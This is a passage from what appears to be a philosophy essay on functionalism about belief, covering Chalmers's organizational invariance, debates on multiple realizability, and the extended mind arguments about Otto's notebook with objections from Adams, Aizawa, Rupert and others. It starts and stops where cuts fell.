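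A sceptic can object that the patient's calm is no evidence, since isomorphs react alike whatever they experience. Chalmers agrees that the patient would report no change and that the report wouldn't be proof. He replies that everyone relies on the assumption that people notice large changes in their experience. The molecules in a normal brain change constantly while the brain's functions stay the same. If a change of material can alter experience without the person noticing, everyone's experience of colour may already be changing, and the sceptic has given up the usual reason for dismissing that idea. The reply is less effective against someone who thinks experience depends on living cells, because ordinary changes of molecules leave the cells alive and replacing them with silicon chips doesn't. According to Mogensen, Chalmers had come to regard the fading argument as stronger than the dancing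 argument by 2010.

Chalmers uses both arguments to claim only that unconscious isomorphs are very unlikely given the laws of nature in our world, not that they are inconceivable. He calls this view nonreductive functionalism.

### What the arguments imply about belief

Joe is mistaken about his experiences only if he still has his old beliefs about them. Someone who thinks that beliefs also need neurons can say that Joe's beliefs faded along with his experiences, so he is no longer a clear-headed believer who is wrong. The preservation of belief is a premise of the fading argument, so the argument can't persuade that person that a silicon system believes anything.

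Chalmers argues for that premise separately in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993). He calls a property an *organizational invariant* if it survives every change that preserves a system's pattern of causal interaction. Flying isn't one, since an aeroplane can keep its internal organization and sit on the ground. Digestion isn't either, because metal parts that interacted like the parts of a stomach wouldn't break down food. But if Lewis and Armstrong are right that a belief is a state with a certain causal role, belief is an invariant, because isomorphs have states with the same causal roles. This argument doesn't need a thought experiment about surgery. The one exception is whatever depends on the surroundings. For example, Inga's copy can't *know* that the museum is on 53rd Street if the museum is somewhere else.

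Searle and others have objected that a computer simulation of a hurricane isn't a hurricane, so a simulated mind needn't be a mind. Chalmers answers that hurricanes by definition involve wind and air, whereas nothing comparable is obviously true of thinking, and that a suitable simulation therefore reproduces all of a mind's organizational invariants. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, point out that digestion can also be described as a function from undigested food to digested food, and that this doesn't make a stomach a computer. The success of computational models of thought is therefore not enough to show that thought is independent of its material. Showing that requires an account of what thinking is, and Chalmers relies on functionalism about belief to provide one.

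Whichever way one argues for it, the principle offers a *sufficient* condition:

If a system is an isomorph of a believer, it is a believer.

The principle doesn't imply that a system has no beliefs if it isn't an isomorph of a believer. Neither Inga's sister nor Block's Martians are isomorphs of Inga. The digital copy of Inga's brain is one if its components match hers. A language model and an agent built on it aren't isomorphs of any person, because their parts don't correspond to a person's neurons or interact as those neurons do, however closely some of their sentences resemble Inga's. The principle doesn't settle whether either of them has beliefs.

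It does imply that if such a model running on one kind of chip has beliefs, then a system with the same causal organization built from another material has them too, given similar surroundings. So for anyone who accepts the functionalist premise, the fact that a model runs on silicon is no objection to its having beliefs.

### Comparing minds and brains at the same grain

*Multiple realizability* is the claim that one kind of mental state can have different physical realizers. Putnam's main evidence for it was that mammals and octopuses can both be hungry, although their brains are very different. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, objected that this comparison uses two grains at once. It counts human and octopus hunger as the same under a very coarse description, that both lead to a search for food, but counts the brains as different because of fine anatomical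 details. If both were described coarsely, the brains might share the same kind of process, and if both were described finely, including which foods each animal looks for and how, the hunger would differ too. The 1999 article of the same name adds that whether two states count as the same depends on the purpose of the classification.

Bechtel and Mundale support their objection with the history of brain mapping. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann compared 55 species of mammals and used one numbering system for the brain areas he thought they shared. Later researchers found 32 visual processing areas in macaques and assumed the results would largely hold for humans. Neuroscientists also use psychological functions to decide the boundaries between brain areas. If creatures with similar psychological functions generally had quite different brains, these methods should have failed.

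This evidence has several problems. Kim (2002), in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, points out that it concerns homologous structures, which different species inherited from a common ancestor. We would expect monkeys and humans to see with similar equipment if both inherited it, so a fair test would look at similar traits that evolved independently. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a post on a philosophy blog, asks what it means to use the *same* grain for minds and brains. Vision, colour vision and trichromatic vision obviously run from coarse to fine, but the matching series of biological descriptions is much less obvious.

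Weiskopf's *The functional unity of special science kinds* describes a case that seems to pass a fair test. People see illusory light or dark stripes, called Mach bands, at the ends of a brightness gradient, and horseshoe crabs are subject to the same effect. The standard explanation is that both have *lateral inhibition*, in which a strongly stimulated receptor damps the signals from its neighbours and so sharpens edges. In the crab's compound eye, a tangle of nearly random fibres does this with the neurotransmitter histamine. A mammal's retina has orderly layers and different types of cells, and uses GABA instead. Engineers have also built silicon retinas that have lateral inhibition without neurotransmitters.

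Neurobiologists classify these mechanisms as different for their own reasons, so the difference doesn't come from a philosopher describing brains too finely. The similarity is also specific, since it includes an odd illusion, Mach bands. Some researchers doubt that lateral inhibition explains this illusion, as Weiskopf acknowledges, but even if they are right, lateral inhibition would still be a shared function with several realizers.

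Weiskopf was also answering Lawrence Shapiro, who argued that corkscrews that work in different ways belong to different scientific kinds, and that corkscrews that work in the same way aren't different realizers of one kind. Weiskopf replied that things that work differently can still form a kind if enough general truths hold of all of them, as they do for systems with lateral inhibition. Psychologists' category of memory could be such a kind, even if its realizers had little physically in common.

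Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, uses memory as his main example. Human memory depends on the hippocampus, and bee memory on very different structures called mushroom bodies. He concludes that memory is probably multiply realizable, though he is a leading critic of the idea that multiple realizability is everywhere. Bechtel and Mundale's question still applies. Bees and people both retain information and use it later, but that doesn't settle whether a bee forgets as a person does, or whether it can combine what it remembers with as many other things.

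The claim that memory is *substrate independent*, meaning that it can occur in any material with the right organization, is incomplete until someone says how much organization is required. Neurons, silicon, or ink with a reader can keep an address and use it to choose a route. Each requirement added to the role can rule out some of these materials, and a detailed enough role might leave only living neurons.

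### How much biology the role contains

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that something like this is true of brains. Chalmers's surgeons need a chip with the same inputs and outputs as a neuron. In the usual picture, these are electrical pulses, but neuroscientists have found that much more is involved. Nitric oxide diffuses through brain tissue and affects cells it reaches. Cells called astrocytes regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control startle responses. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them, so some of the processes that keep the brain alive also handle information.

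A neuron also changes itself, and Cao counts these changes among its outputs because they affect how it will respond later. Someone copying a few hundred milliseconds of a brain's activity might be able to ignore this plasticity, but not someone copying its learning or memory. The replacement chip would therefore need to detect and release the right chemicals and alter itself at the right rate. Each of these functions restricts what the chip could be made of. Cao notes that a green duplicate of the brain may be impossible even though being greyish-pink isn't one of the brain's functions, because probably no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does.

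Cao herself says that none of this contradicts organizational invariance, which is only a claim about what would be true of an isomorph if there were one. Mogensen, citing her paper and Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2016 work on mind and metabolism, likewise argues that the principle could be true even if nothing without neurons and similar cells could be an isomorph of a conscious brain. Chalmers had accepted this too. The principle could therefore be true and still imply nothing about any computer that anyone could build.

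Defenders of digital copies have a good reply to the objection about chemicals. In Chalmers's thought experiment, chips need real chemistry only where they border living neurons. Once they have replaced a whole region, they can pass one another numbers instead. A CSA could include a component for the concentration of nitric oxide in each tiny volume of the brain, and the copy would have the same pattern of interactions without containing any gas. Chalmers sees every reason to think the laws governing these processes are computable.

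Cao answers that even if computers could simulate a brain in theory, they might not be able to do it within the time and space physically available. Simulating the interaction of two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computation, and a brain contains a vast number of proteins. A copy could run slowly, but Cao thinks the significance of many mental states depends partly on how fast they respond to the world. A copy of Inga that took a year to react to a car would not have her behavioural dispositions, so it wouldn't meet even Chalmers's own standard.

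It may not be necessary to copy the proteins, however. Chalmers points out that brains are noisy. If someone's thinking depended on the tenth decimal place of some quantity, random fluctuations would constantly disrupt it. A copy that leaves out such details will sometimes act differently from the original, but it will still do something the original might well have done. Mazviita Chirimuuta, in a passage that Cao quotes, similarly observes that living things keep their functions stable despite constant disturbance. The patterns that matter might then be visible only at a level above individual cells, as the shape of a tornado is visible only above the level of the air molecules. Cao doubts that such patterns will turn out to have different physical realizers, but this is an unsettled question for neuroscience.

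Cao accepts that her position leads towards chauvinism about biology, and calls herself a chauvinistic functionalist. Anyone who thinks that Block's Martians have beliefs will see this as a reason to look for a coarser functional role.

### Whether the biological arguments reach belief and memory

Many of the biological arguments are about consciousness. In 2025 Anil Seth argued that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms and not on computation alone, and Block asked whether it depends on the computational roles of brain states or on the biological mechanisms that fill those roles. Someone could accept all their arguments for living matter and still think that a machine without experiences remembers an address. Block took a similar view in 1978, when he was much more troubled by the idea that the nation of China could feel pain than by the idea that it could think.

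These arguments would affect belief if a state had to belong to a conscious subject, or have a conscious feel, to be a belief. Chalmers mentions philosophers who class belief with experience, but he disagrees with them. Standing beliefs are hard to classify this way, since Inga still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street while she is dreaming of something else. A defender can reply that a standing belief must be able to become conscious, or that only conscious beings have beliefs. Either reply would need its own argument, because neither follows from the claim that consciousness requires living cells.

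Cao's argument is different because it concerns functional organization and, as she says explicitly, not consciousness. It applies directly to memory, since learning depends on the plasticity that she thinks is hard to reproduce. But her reservations are about the whole collection of states and processes that make up a mind in ordinary life. She is agnostic, or even optimistic, about reproducing very specific capacities in other materials, because far fewer of the brain's functions matter to them. Storing an address and producing it on request is one such capacity. Inga's belief is less specific. It can combine with almost anything else she believes or wants, which makes it harder to separate from the rest of her mind, but a functionalist can describe those combinations without mentioning nitric oxide.

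Suppose engineers copied Inga's brain without the astrocytes, and the copy still remembered the museum's address and walked there, but took longer than Inga would to learn a new address. The copy would not be her isomorph, so organizational invariance wouldn't guarantee that it had any beliefs. If belief is defined by a coarse role, the copy would believe that the museum is on 53rd Street, and its slow learning would be no more relevant than a slow human learner's. If the role includes the human rate of learning, the copy would have something slightly different from a human memory. Further research on astrocytes could explain why the copy learns slowly, but it couldn't determine which of these roles defines belief.

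## Stored information ready to guide action, 1998

Anyone who defines belief by a coarse functional role needs a reason for leaving out details such as the human rate of learning. Clark and Chalmers offered one in 1998. They argued that a written note in a man's notebook can be one of his beliefs, because what matters is whether stored information is ready to guide his reasoning and behaviour when it becomes relevant. They were asking where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins, but their answer also depends on how detailed the role is. Ink and brain tissue have so little in common that only a coarse role could cover both.

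### Falling blocks and the parity principle

The argument starts with the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps at the bottom of the screen. Clark and Chalmers describe three people judging whether a shape will fit. One imagines it rotating. Another presses a button that rotates it on the screen. The third lives in the future and has a neural implant that can rotate an image of the shape as fast as the computer does.

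Using the implant seems to be as much a part of thinking as using one's imagination. But the implant performs the same computation as the button and screen, so it is hard to see why only the implant should count as part of thinking. Replying that the screen is outside the skull assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the skull is the boundary of thinking.

Using the button is faster than rotating the shape mentally. According to figures that Clark and Chalmers take from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with the button (200 to select it and 100 for the rotation) and about 1,000 mentally. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits, not just to put it in position. They called this an *epistemic action*, one that changes the world to make thinking easier. Pouring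 cement into a hole in a dam is not an epistemic action, because its purpose is to fill the hole.

The timings explain why players would use the screen for work they could do in their heads, but they don't show that what happens on the screen is thinking. To show that, Clark and Chalmers need what became known as the *parity principle*. Suppose that, while someone performs a task, part of the world functions as a process that we would unhesitatingly call cognitive if it went on in the head. According to the principle, that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

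The parity principle rules out treating two processes differently because of where they happen, but it doesn't say which processes are cognitive. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark says people already implicitly grasp what cognitive processes do in guiding intelligent behaviour. He imagines Martians born with the fast-rotation equipment and thinks nobody would hesitate to say they were rotating shapes mentally. An outside process therefore needn't work like anything in a human brain to count as cognitive. Someone with a more demanding idea of cognition can accept the principle unchanged but apply it to fewer things.

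A player also can't use the button once she leaves the computer, whereas her brain is always with her. Clark and Chalmers agree that this matters, but think it shows only that a person must be able to rely on the outside resource. Their next example therefore uses a portable one.

### Two arguments for Otto's belief

Otto, the man who looks up the museum's address in his notebook, has Alzheimer's disease and relies on the notebook as Inga relies on her memory. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, and they give two arguments.

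One argument is that if information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, Otto's notebook entry should count too. Inga's standing belief is available to her consciousness and ready to guide her actions. Otto's entry is also there when he needs it, and together with his desire to see the exhibition, it leads him to make the same walk. This argument requires functionalism about standing beliefs, and the role must be defined coarsely enough for both a notebook entry and a memory to fill it.

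The other argument is about explanation. We explain Inga's walk by saying that she wanted to see the exhibition and believed that the museum was on 53rd Street. Someone who thinks Otto lacked this belief has to say that he believed the museum was at the address in his notebook, and that this address was 53rd Street. The same belief about the notebook would appear in explanations of many other things Otto does. Clark and Chalmers call this "one step too many", since nobody explains Inga's walk by mentioning her beliefs about her memory. This argument rests only on the assumption that we should ascribe the beliefs that explain a person's behaviour most simply, so it doesn't require defining belief by its role.

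Many critics hold that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, which leads him to look there and form a new belief about the street. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and says it is still the most common response to the example. He replies that Inga could also be described as taking two steps, but that this would be psychologically unreal, because she simply uses her memory without forming beliefs about it. He says Otto is so used to his notebook that he uses it in the same way.

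This reply explains why Otto walks to 53rd Street better than it explains why he looks in his notebook. Otto takes out the notebook and turns its pages, and Inga does nothing comparable. The natural explanation is that he thought the address was in there. Clark could say that habit is enough to explain it, as it is when someone reaches for a light switch in a familiar room. He could also accept that Otto has a belief about the notebook, because Otto could still have one about the museum. Inga may well believe that she has a good memory for addresses, and she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. The critics need to show that Otto has *only* the belief about the notebook.

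Clark and Chalmers then imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote in his notebook, by mistake, that the museum was on 51st Street. If notebook entries can be beliefs, the two men have different beliefs about the museum even though their brains are the same.

Putnam had already argued, in a different way, that identical twins could differ in what they believe. On his imaginary Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, so a person there who says "water is wet" has a belief about a different substance. But Putnam's twins behave identically, which led many philosophers to doubt that the difference in their beliefs explained anything they did. Otto and Twin Otto do behave differently, since Otto walks to 53rd Street and Twin Otto walks to 51st.

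However, the Twin Otto example only shows what follows if Otto's notebook entry is a belief. It isn't independent evidence that the entry is one. Someone who prefers the two-step explanation will say that each twin believes the museum is at the address in his own notebook, and that they start to disagree about the street only when they read their notebooks.

Clark and Chalmers propose that people ought to use the word "belief" in a wider way that includes the entry, because the word would then pick out a more unified kind of state and be more useful in explanations. They don't claim that ordinary English already uses it this way. Opponents can fairly reply by trying to show that a narrower notion of belief or memory explains more.

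### Conditions on the notebook

A guidebook that a tourist opens once is not a store of her beliefs. To say why Otto's notebook is different, Clark and Chalmers list four features of his case:

| Condition | What it means for Otto | Present role or history |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant | Present role, if it concerns what he is disposed to do |
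| Easy access | He can get the information without difficulty | Present role |
| Automatic endorsement | He accepts what he reads without checking it | Present role |
| Past endorsement | He consciously accepted the information earlier, and it is there because he did | History |

The constant-use condition could also require a history of use. Suppose Otto lost his notebook this morning and replaced it with a perfect copy. He is disposed to consult the copy whenever it would help, but has not yet done so. Clark and Chalmers mention in a footnote that the condition can be read as purely about dispositions, in which case the new notebook satisfies it.

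Clark and Chalmers are less sure about past endorsement, because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. If a surgeon secretly gave Inga a memory that the museum was on 51st Street, she would confidently walk there. It would be odd to deny that she believed it just because she had never consciously accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* points out that the condition also fits badly with functionalism. A belief's origin would matter only if it were essential to how the belief functions, and it is unclear how anyone could show that. Clark and Chalmers suggest either removing the historical element or relying mostly on present features, and in *Memento's Revenge* Clark lists only the other three conditions.

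Suppose a prankster imitates Otto's handwriting and changes the address in his notebook to 51st Street. Otto would trust the entry, so without the past-endorsement condition, he believes it before he has seen it. If past endorsement is required, he doesn't believe it until he reads it. Clark and Chalmers ask what Otto believes if someone tampers with his notebook, but they don't answer. Without the condition, a person might also believe a great deal of text that she has never read. This implication later became one of the main objections to their view.

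The conditions can hold to different degrees. If the owner of a diary often says "I don't know" without opening it, its contents are less clearly her beliefs than Otto's entries are his. A waiter could store some of a regular customer's beliefs about which meals the customer likes best, if the customer relied on him enough. Clark excludes Google on a mobile phone because people don't automatically accept what they find there, but that depends on its users and could change.

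Otto can't read his notebook in the shower or in the dark, but Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she is asleep or drunk, so occasional interruptions can't rule out a belief. Speed isn't decisive either. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. They say she believes that the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can retrieve the information, though they would be more reluctant to say so if she needed a psychotherapist's help.

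In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark says that he and Chalmers favour a "rather coarse" role for standing beliefs. The agent must typically trust the information, and it must guide choice, reasoning and behaviour in roughly the usual ways. Any differences should be small enough that an agent with them could join a human community without causing constant misunderstandings. This is what he means by a *coarse systemic role*, which doesn't include the details of how a store works.

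Clark concedes that information in a public place is probably never poised to guide action in quite the way information in the brain is. But requiring an exact match would be too strict. The details probably vary from one person to another, and from hour to hour in the same person, and an alien with slightly slower recall than ours would surely still have beliefs. This shows that some differences are acceptable, but not that Otto's are. Clark admits that he can't see how to argue further with someone whose intuitions differ.

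### Does it matter that Otto has to look?

The philosopher Keith Butler objected in 1998 that "Otto has to look at his notebook while Inga has to look at nothing", as Clark quotes him. Butler thought that such different ways of getting the same result needed different explanations.

Clark and Chalmers had already considered a similar objection. They replied that if Otto and his notebook form a single cognitive system, information passing from page to brain is moving within that system, so calling it perception assumes that the notebook is outside it. They agreed that Otto, unlike Inga, has a visual experience when he retrieves the address, but denied that this matters to whether he has the belief. In the film *The Terminator*, a robot recalls information by seeing it displayed in front of him, and they thought this was no reason to deny that he believed it beforehand.

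Other philosophers suggested more specific differences. Martin Davies pointed out that Otto could misread his notebook. Clark answered that Inga can also make mistakes when retrieving something her memory has stored correctly. Davies added that other people can read a notebook, whereas only Inga has access to her memories. Clark thinks this is just how human brains happen to work. If someone else could access her memories, they would still be hers.

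Butler also argued that the brain always makes the final decision about what a person does, so only the brain belongs to the cognitive system. Clark replied that this argument would exclude much of the brain as well. If the frontal lobes made every final decision, Inga's stored knowledge of the address would not be part of her mind either.

In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers later calls his and Clark's reply about perception "something of a stretch", because Otto obviously does see his notebook. He considers one version of the perception objection by far the strongest. It holds that the mind consists of what happens between perception and action, so anything a person can reach only by perceiving it is outside her mind. His best answer is that extended beliefs can explain behaviour much as ordinary ones do, so perhaps we should stop treating perception and action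 as the mind's boundary. He admits that this would mean revising our usual idea of the mind.

The objection in effect adds a requirement to the functional role of belief: a subject must be able to retrieve the information without perceiving it. Inga meets this requirement and Otto doesn't. Clark tests it by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and later send them to the visual system to be read. Most people would probably say that the Martians have memories. If so, information retrieved by reading can still count as memory, and the objection has to rely on Otto's words being outside his body. Someone who thinks perception is a real boundary can accept that, but then she can't also claim that location doesn't matter.

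### Records that other people can change

Sterelny (2004), in *Externalism, Epistemic Artefacts and The Extended Mind*, argued that outside records differ from memories for reasons that have little to do with their location outside the body. The parts of an organism evolved to cooperate, so the signals between them became reliable and need little checking. Notebooks, diaries and maps are in a shared space where other people may want to deceive their users. Parsell (2006) explains that, in Sterelny's view, using outside records doesn't simply save mental effort, because finding one's way in such an environment takes intelligence.

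This is a problem for automatic endorsement. If a sensible person has to be on guard against forged or altered records, she can't treat them as she treats her own memory. Sterelny concluded that outside records are useful tools but not parts of a person's cognitive system.

Clark accepts that people check much of what they perceive, but not that they check all of it. In experiments on *change blindness*, people watch a short film and often miss large changes while attending to something else. Clark suggests that this happens because they rely on the scene to stay the same instead of storing its details in memory. This strategy usually works because scenes rarely change unnoticed, though stage magicians exploit it.

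He therefore makes the notebook's status depend on how Otto treats it. If Otto discovers that someone has been altering the entries and starts to double-check them, the notebook stops being part of his cognitive system. Similarly, a person who thinks that aliens are inserting thoughts into his mind may become as wary of those thoughts as of a stranger's claims.

Sterelny could answer that what matters is how easily others can deceive Otto, whether or not Otto worries about it. Clark replies that memory is also vulnerable, since psychologists can lead people to remember things that never happened. He thinks the relevant standard is the normal level of risk in a person's surroundings, and that the precautions people actually take are a good guide to that level.

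They are a good guide for careful people, but a gullible Otto would take no precautions even if his neighbours rewrote the notebook every night. On Clark's account, he would acquire new beliefs whenever they rewrote it. This is less strange than it sounds, because a gullible person with a normal memory also believes whatever his neighbours tell him. But that person has to hear their stories first, while Otto wouldn't even have to open the notebook. Requiring past endorsement would avoid this result, but it would make belief depend partly on history again.

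### Where belief and experience come apart

Clark and Chalmers allow that a person's experiences may depend only on what is inside her. Their argument is only about standing beliefs. Even if a belief must be *available* to consciousness, Otto's notebook entry qualifies, because he can read it. The most consistent way to exclude the entry is to count only occurrent beliefs as real beliefs, but then Inga didn't believe that the museum was on 53rd Street until she thought about it.

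Gertler gives a related reply. She agrees that the notebook is as much part of Otto's mind as his ordinary standing beliefs are, but concludes that standing beliefs aren't part of anyone's mind. This keeps the usual boundary of the mind but leaves open whether Otto *has* the belief.

Chalmers later suggested why belief might extend into a notebook when experience doesn't. Information involved in conscious experience has to be directly available for controlling what a person does. A standing belief only has to be available to consciousness, and through it to control. Otto can become conscious of his notebook entry by reading it, and then use it to guide his walk. But the entry on the page isn't directly available for control, so it isn't part of his experience.

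Otto is conscious, so his case doesn't show that a machine with no experiences could believe anything. On Chalmers's two-step account, such a machine would have no standing beliefs, since it would have no consciousness for the information to reach. The coarse role Clark states doesn't require that information reach consciousness.

### Two theses about extended minds

Farkas says in *Two versions of the extended mind thesis* that most discussions of Otto fail to distinguish two claims. The *location thesis* is that the physical basis of a mental state can be partly outside the body. The *role thesis* is that a state can be a standing belief even if it produces conscious thoughts in a somewhat different way from normal beliefs.

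Clark's own example of Diva supports the location thesis. Brain damage leaves her unable to do division, but an external silicon circuit lets her divide just as before. Part of the realizer is now outside her head, but its role is the same. Farkas thinks that even Descartes could have accepted this, because he regarded the human body as a machine and had no reason to object to an additional part. The example also doesn't imply that a robot vacuum cleaner has a mind, since Diva had one before she got the circuit.

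Otto's case differs because the role has changed too. If Inga learns the museum has moved, she gives up her old belief and adjusts many related ones. Otto has to cross out the old address himself and look for other entries that might now be wrong, such as the address of the museum's café. Defenders can reply that ordinary believers also fail to connect what they know. For example, someone can believe both that he is seeing the dentist on Wednesday afternoon and that he is going to a lecture at the same time.

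Either kind of change can occur without the other:

| | Normal role | Altered role |
|---|---|---|
| **Realizer inside the head** | Inga's memory | A Martian's memory that works like a notebook |
| **Realizer partly outside** | Diva's circuit | Otto's notebook |

The Martian comes from the philosopher Mark Sprevak. Farkas adds a forgetful Otto who gets his addresses by asking an immaterial spirit. The spirit has no location, so consulting it doesn't extend Otto's mind in space, yet people who deny that the notebook gives Otto a belief would probably deny that the spirit does. She concludes that the disagreement over the notebook is about its role rather than its location.

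The role thesis doesn't apply to conscious experiences. If surgeons replaced part of Diva's visual system with a circuit, it would either produce the same experience or not, and accepting a looser role wouldn't change which. But on every plausible theory, standing beliefs depend at least partly on their roles, so people can argue about which differences matter.

Chalmers agreed that Diva's case was too easy, and restated the extended mind thesis so that it requires extension through perception and action. He didn't adopt Farkas's role thesis as a replacement, because it isn't directly about extension and leaves out Tetris. Farkas (2019), in *Extended mental features*, replied in effect that Tetris should be left out. Everyone agrees about what the player sees and thinks, and the screen may only be a cause of it. She proposed simply asking whether Otto has the belief. Otto's notebook entry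 and Inga's memory have the same macro-functional role, because they lead to the same action when combined with the same desire. They differ in the details of how they are retrieved and updated, which she calls their micro-functional role.

Adams and Aizawa, two of the best-known critics of the extended mind, accept that a circuit like Diva's could be part of her thinking. But they deny that Otto's notebook is part of his, partly because human memory shows regular effects that notebooks don't.

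## Must a memory store behave like human memory? 2001 to 2011

In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), Adams and Aizawa drew on laboratory research to argue that human memory follows regular patterns, such as better recall for the beginning and end of a list, and that notepads, photo albums and card files probably show no such patterns. Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) described two more effects and worked out what would happen if the experimental subjects could use notebooks. If a store of information has to show these effects to count as memory, the role of memory is much more detailed than Clark and Chalmers supposed, and Otto's notebook doesn't fill it.

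### Lists, pairs and sentences

People who study a list of words best recall those at the beginning (the *primacy effect*) and at the end (the *recency effect*). In 1962 the psychologist Bennet Murdock gave people lists of 10 to 40 words, one word every one or two seconds, and asked them to recall as many as they could in any order. They did best on the first three or four words and roughly the last eight, and about equally badly on the rest. In 1966 Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz used lists of 15 words and made some people count for 30 seconds before recalling them. Counting removed the advantage of the last words but not that of the first. The usual explanation is that the last few words are still in a short-term store when the list ends, and counting pushes them out.

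*Negative transfer* is the harm that earlier learning does to later learning. In Rupert's example, people memorize the names of married couples, such as John and Sally, until they can give the wife's name when they hear the husband's. The experimenter then announces that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and John is now married to Mary. People learn the new pairs significantly more slowly than they learned the old ones, and more slowly than they would learn a list of new names. They seem to have trouble blocking out the old names.

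The *generation effect* is the advantage people get from making up their own connections between things they have to learn. In 1969 Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower had one group read sentences that linked pairs of words, such as "The cow chased the ball", while another group made up its own sentence for each pair. Later, everyone saw the first word of each pair and had to supply the second. The people who had made up their own sentences did significantly better.

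Now suppose everyone has a notebook. Someone who writes down a list can read out the eleventh word as easily as the first. Someone who writes "John, Mary" on a new page gets the answer right the first time, whatever is written on the old page. If the word "ball" is on the page next to "cow", it doesn't matter who made up the sentence connecting them. Rupert predicted these results rather than reporting them, but they are hard to doubt.

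Rupert also mentions the rate at which people forget. Much of the data fits a power law, on which the amount a person can recall after a time *t* is proportional to *t*⁻ᵇ, where *b* is a positive number. If *b* were 0.5, recall would halve between day 1 and day 4, but wouldn't halve again until day 16. People lose notebooks too, but there is no reason to expect what he calls "list-losing curves" to have that shape.

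A defender could design a notebook that showed some of these effects. For instance, someone might find a very cluttered notebook easier to search if she had made up the sentences herself. Rupert answers that she could just as well write everything on one page. People who use notebooks can avoid these effects, but people who rely on their own memories can't. A defender also can't set aside all the effects as breakdowns of memory, because the generation effect helps people remember.

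Some of these differences have little to do with Otto's case. His notebook is supposed to hold standing beliefs, and the recency effect in Murdock's test seems to come from a short-term store that empties within half a minute. Inga's belief about the museum's address isn't in that store either. But another of Rupert's examples does concern how people use information in everyday life. To follow a long conversation, a person has to keep track of what everyone has said. Someone who tried to do this on paper, writing frantically and flipping back through the pages, would ruin the conversation. Here the notebook fails even by a coarse standard, because the information would arrive too late to guide what she says next, while a delay of a few seconds usually doesn't matter when someone looks up a museum's address.

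### The charge of behaviourism

Adams and Aizawa think that the defenders of Otto need a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process cognitive wherever it happens. On their own account, cognitive processes involve representations that, unlike written words, don't get their meaning from social convention. Cognitive processes are also causal processes of particular kinds, which psychologists identify partly by laws of memory like those above. The question of how detailed a functional role must be depends on this second condition.

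Adams and Aizawa used it to pose a dilemma, which Clark quotes and answers in *Supersizing the Mind* (2008). If Clark and Chalmers mean that the processes connecting Otto to his notebook are just like the ones in Inga's head, they have their facts wrong. If they mean only that Otto and Inga use different capacities to produce similar behaviour, they are behaviourists, a view philosophers had abandoned for good reasons. Adams and Aizawa thought the second reading was more likely.

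Clark replies that they have left out a position between the two. "It is coarse systemic role that matters," he writes, meaning the way stored information is "poised to guide reasoning" as well as behaviour. Reasoning includes conscious inferences that never lead to action. Suppose Inga wants to see the exhibition, works out that 53rd Street is too far to walk, and stays at home. Her neighbour, who has never heard of the museum, also stays at home. Both do the same thing that evening, but only Inga used the address in her reasoning. Otto could reach the same conclusion after reading his notebook. Clark adds that common-sense functionalism also excludes Block's lookup machine.

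This answers the charge of behaviourism, but it doesn't show that the coarse role, rather than some finer one, makes a state a belief. To show that, Clark relies on a version of Block's argument about Martians. Suppose psychologists met aliens whose memories showed no recency effect and no *priming*, in which meeting one word makes a related word easier to recognize. Clark thinks it would be absurdly human-centred to conclude that the aliens remembered nothing.

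Like Clark's alien with slightly slow recall, these aliens show only that some differences don't matter. A critic can agree that the aliens remember things and still think the notebook lacks something that Inga and the aliens have.

### Whether the broad category explains anything

Rupert can accept the aliens too. Clark and Chalmers claim that a wider notion of belief would be more useful in explanations, and Rupert asks what psychologists would gain from a category broad enough to include both brains and notebooks. He calls this category *generic memory*. In this sense, a person remembers something if she has some sort of access to the information.

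If generic memory includes both remembering something and looking it up, a man who lives in a library has generic memory of everything in its books. This doesn't explain why he can answer questions that defeat other people, because most people could find the answers if they had enough time and cared enough. To explain why he succeeds when someone else fails, a psychologist has to say whether each of them remembers the answer or has to look it up. Similarly, if Otto writes down a list of word pairs and a woman called Sarah memorizes it, they will perform differently when tested. The explanation has to mention that Otto reads his answers, which the category of generic memory leaves out.

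Clark thinks it is too early to rule out a science that covers both. Mathematical laws of the same form describe ant colonies and the World Wide Web, and geochemistry exists even though chemists and geologists use different methods. There might be a useful theory of how information is stored, transformed and retrieved, whether in neurons or on paper. In any case, he says, processes inside the head are varied too. Consciously seeing a cup and using vision to guide the hand towards it seem to involve quite different computations.

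Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply that a judgment isn't unwise just because it could turn out to be wrong, and that Clark hasn't produced a single law of the kind he hopes for. They add that a general theory of information wouldn't be enough, because DVD players, phones and cameras all process information, but not the way brains do. Their evidence is that brains can process language, recognize faces in varying conditions and drive cars, while these devices can't. Computers now do all of these things. They might still do them by different principles than brains, but a critic can no longer infer that from a difference in ability.

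Rupert has the stronger argument about laboratory psychology. Whether a learner has a notebook matters a great deal for predicting a learning curve. But people also use memories and beliefs to explain everyday actions. The generation effect doesn't help explain why Otto is walking towards 53rd Street, or predict where he will go if the museum is closed. Rupert has shown that the coarse category is nearly useless for laboratory psychology, but Clark never meant it for that purpose.

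### Memories that change in storage

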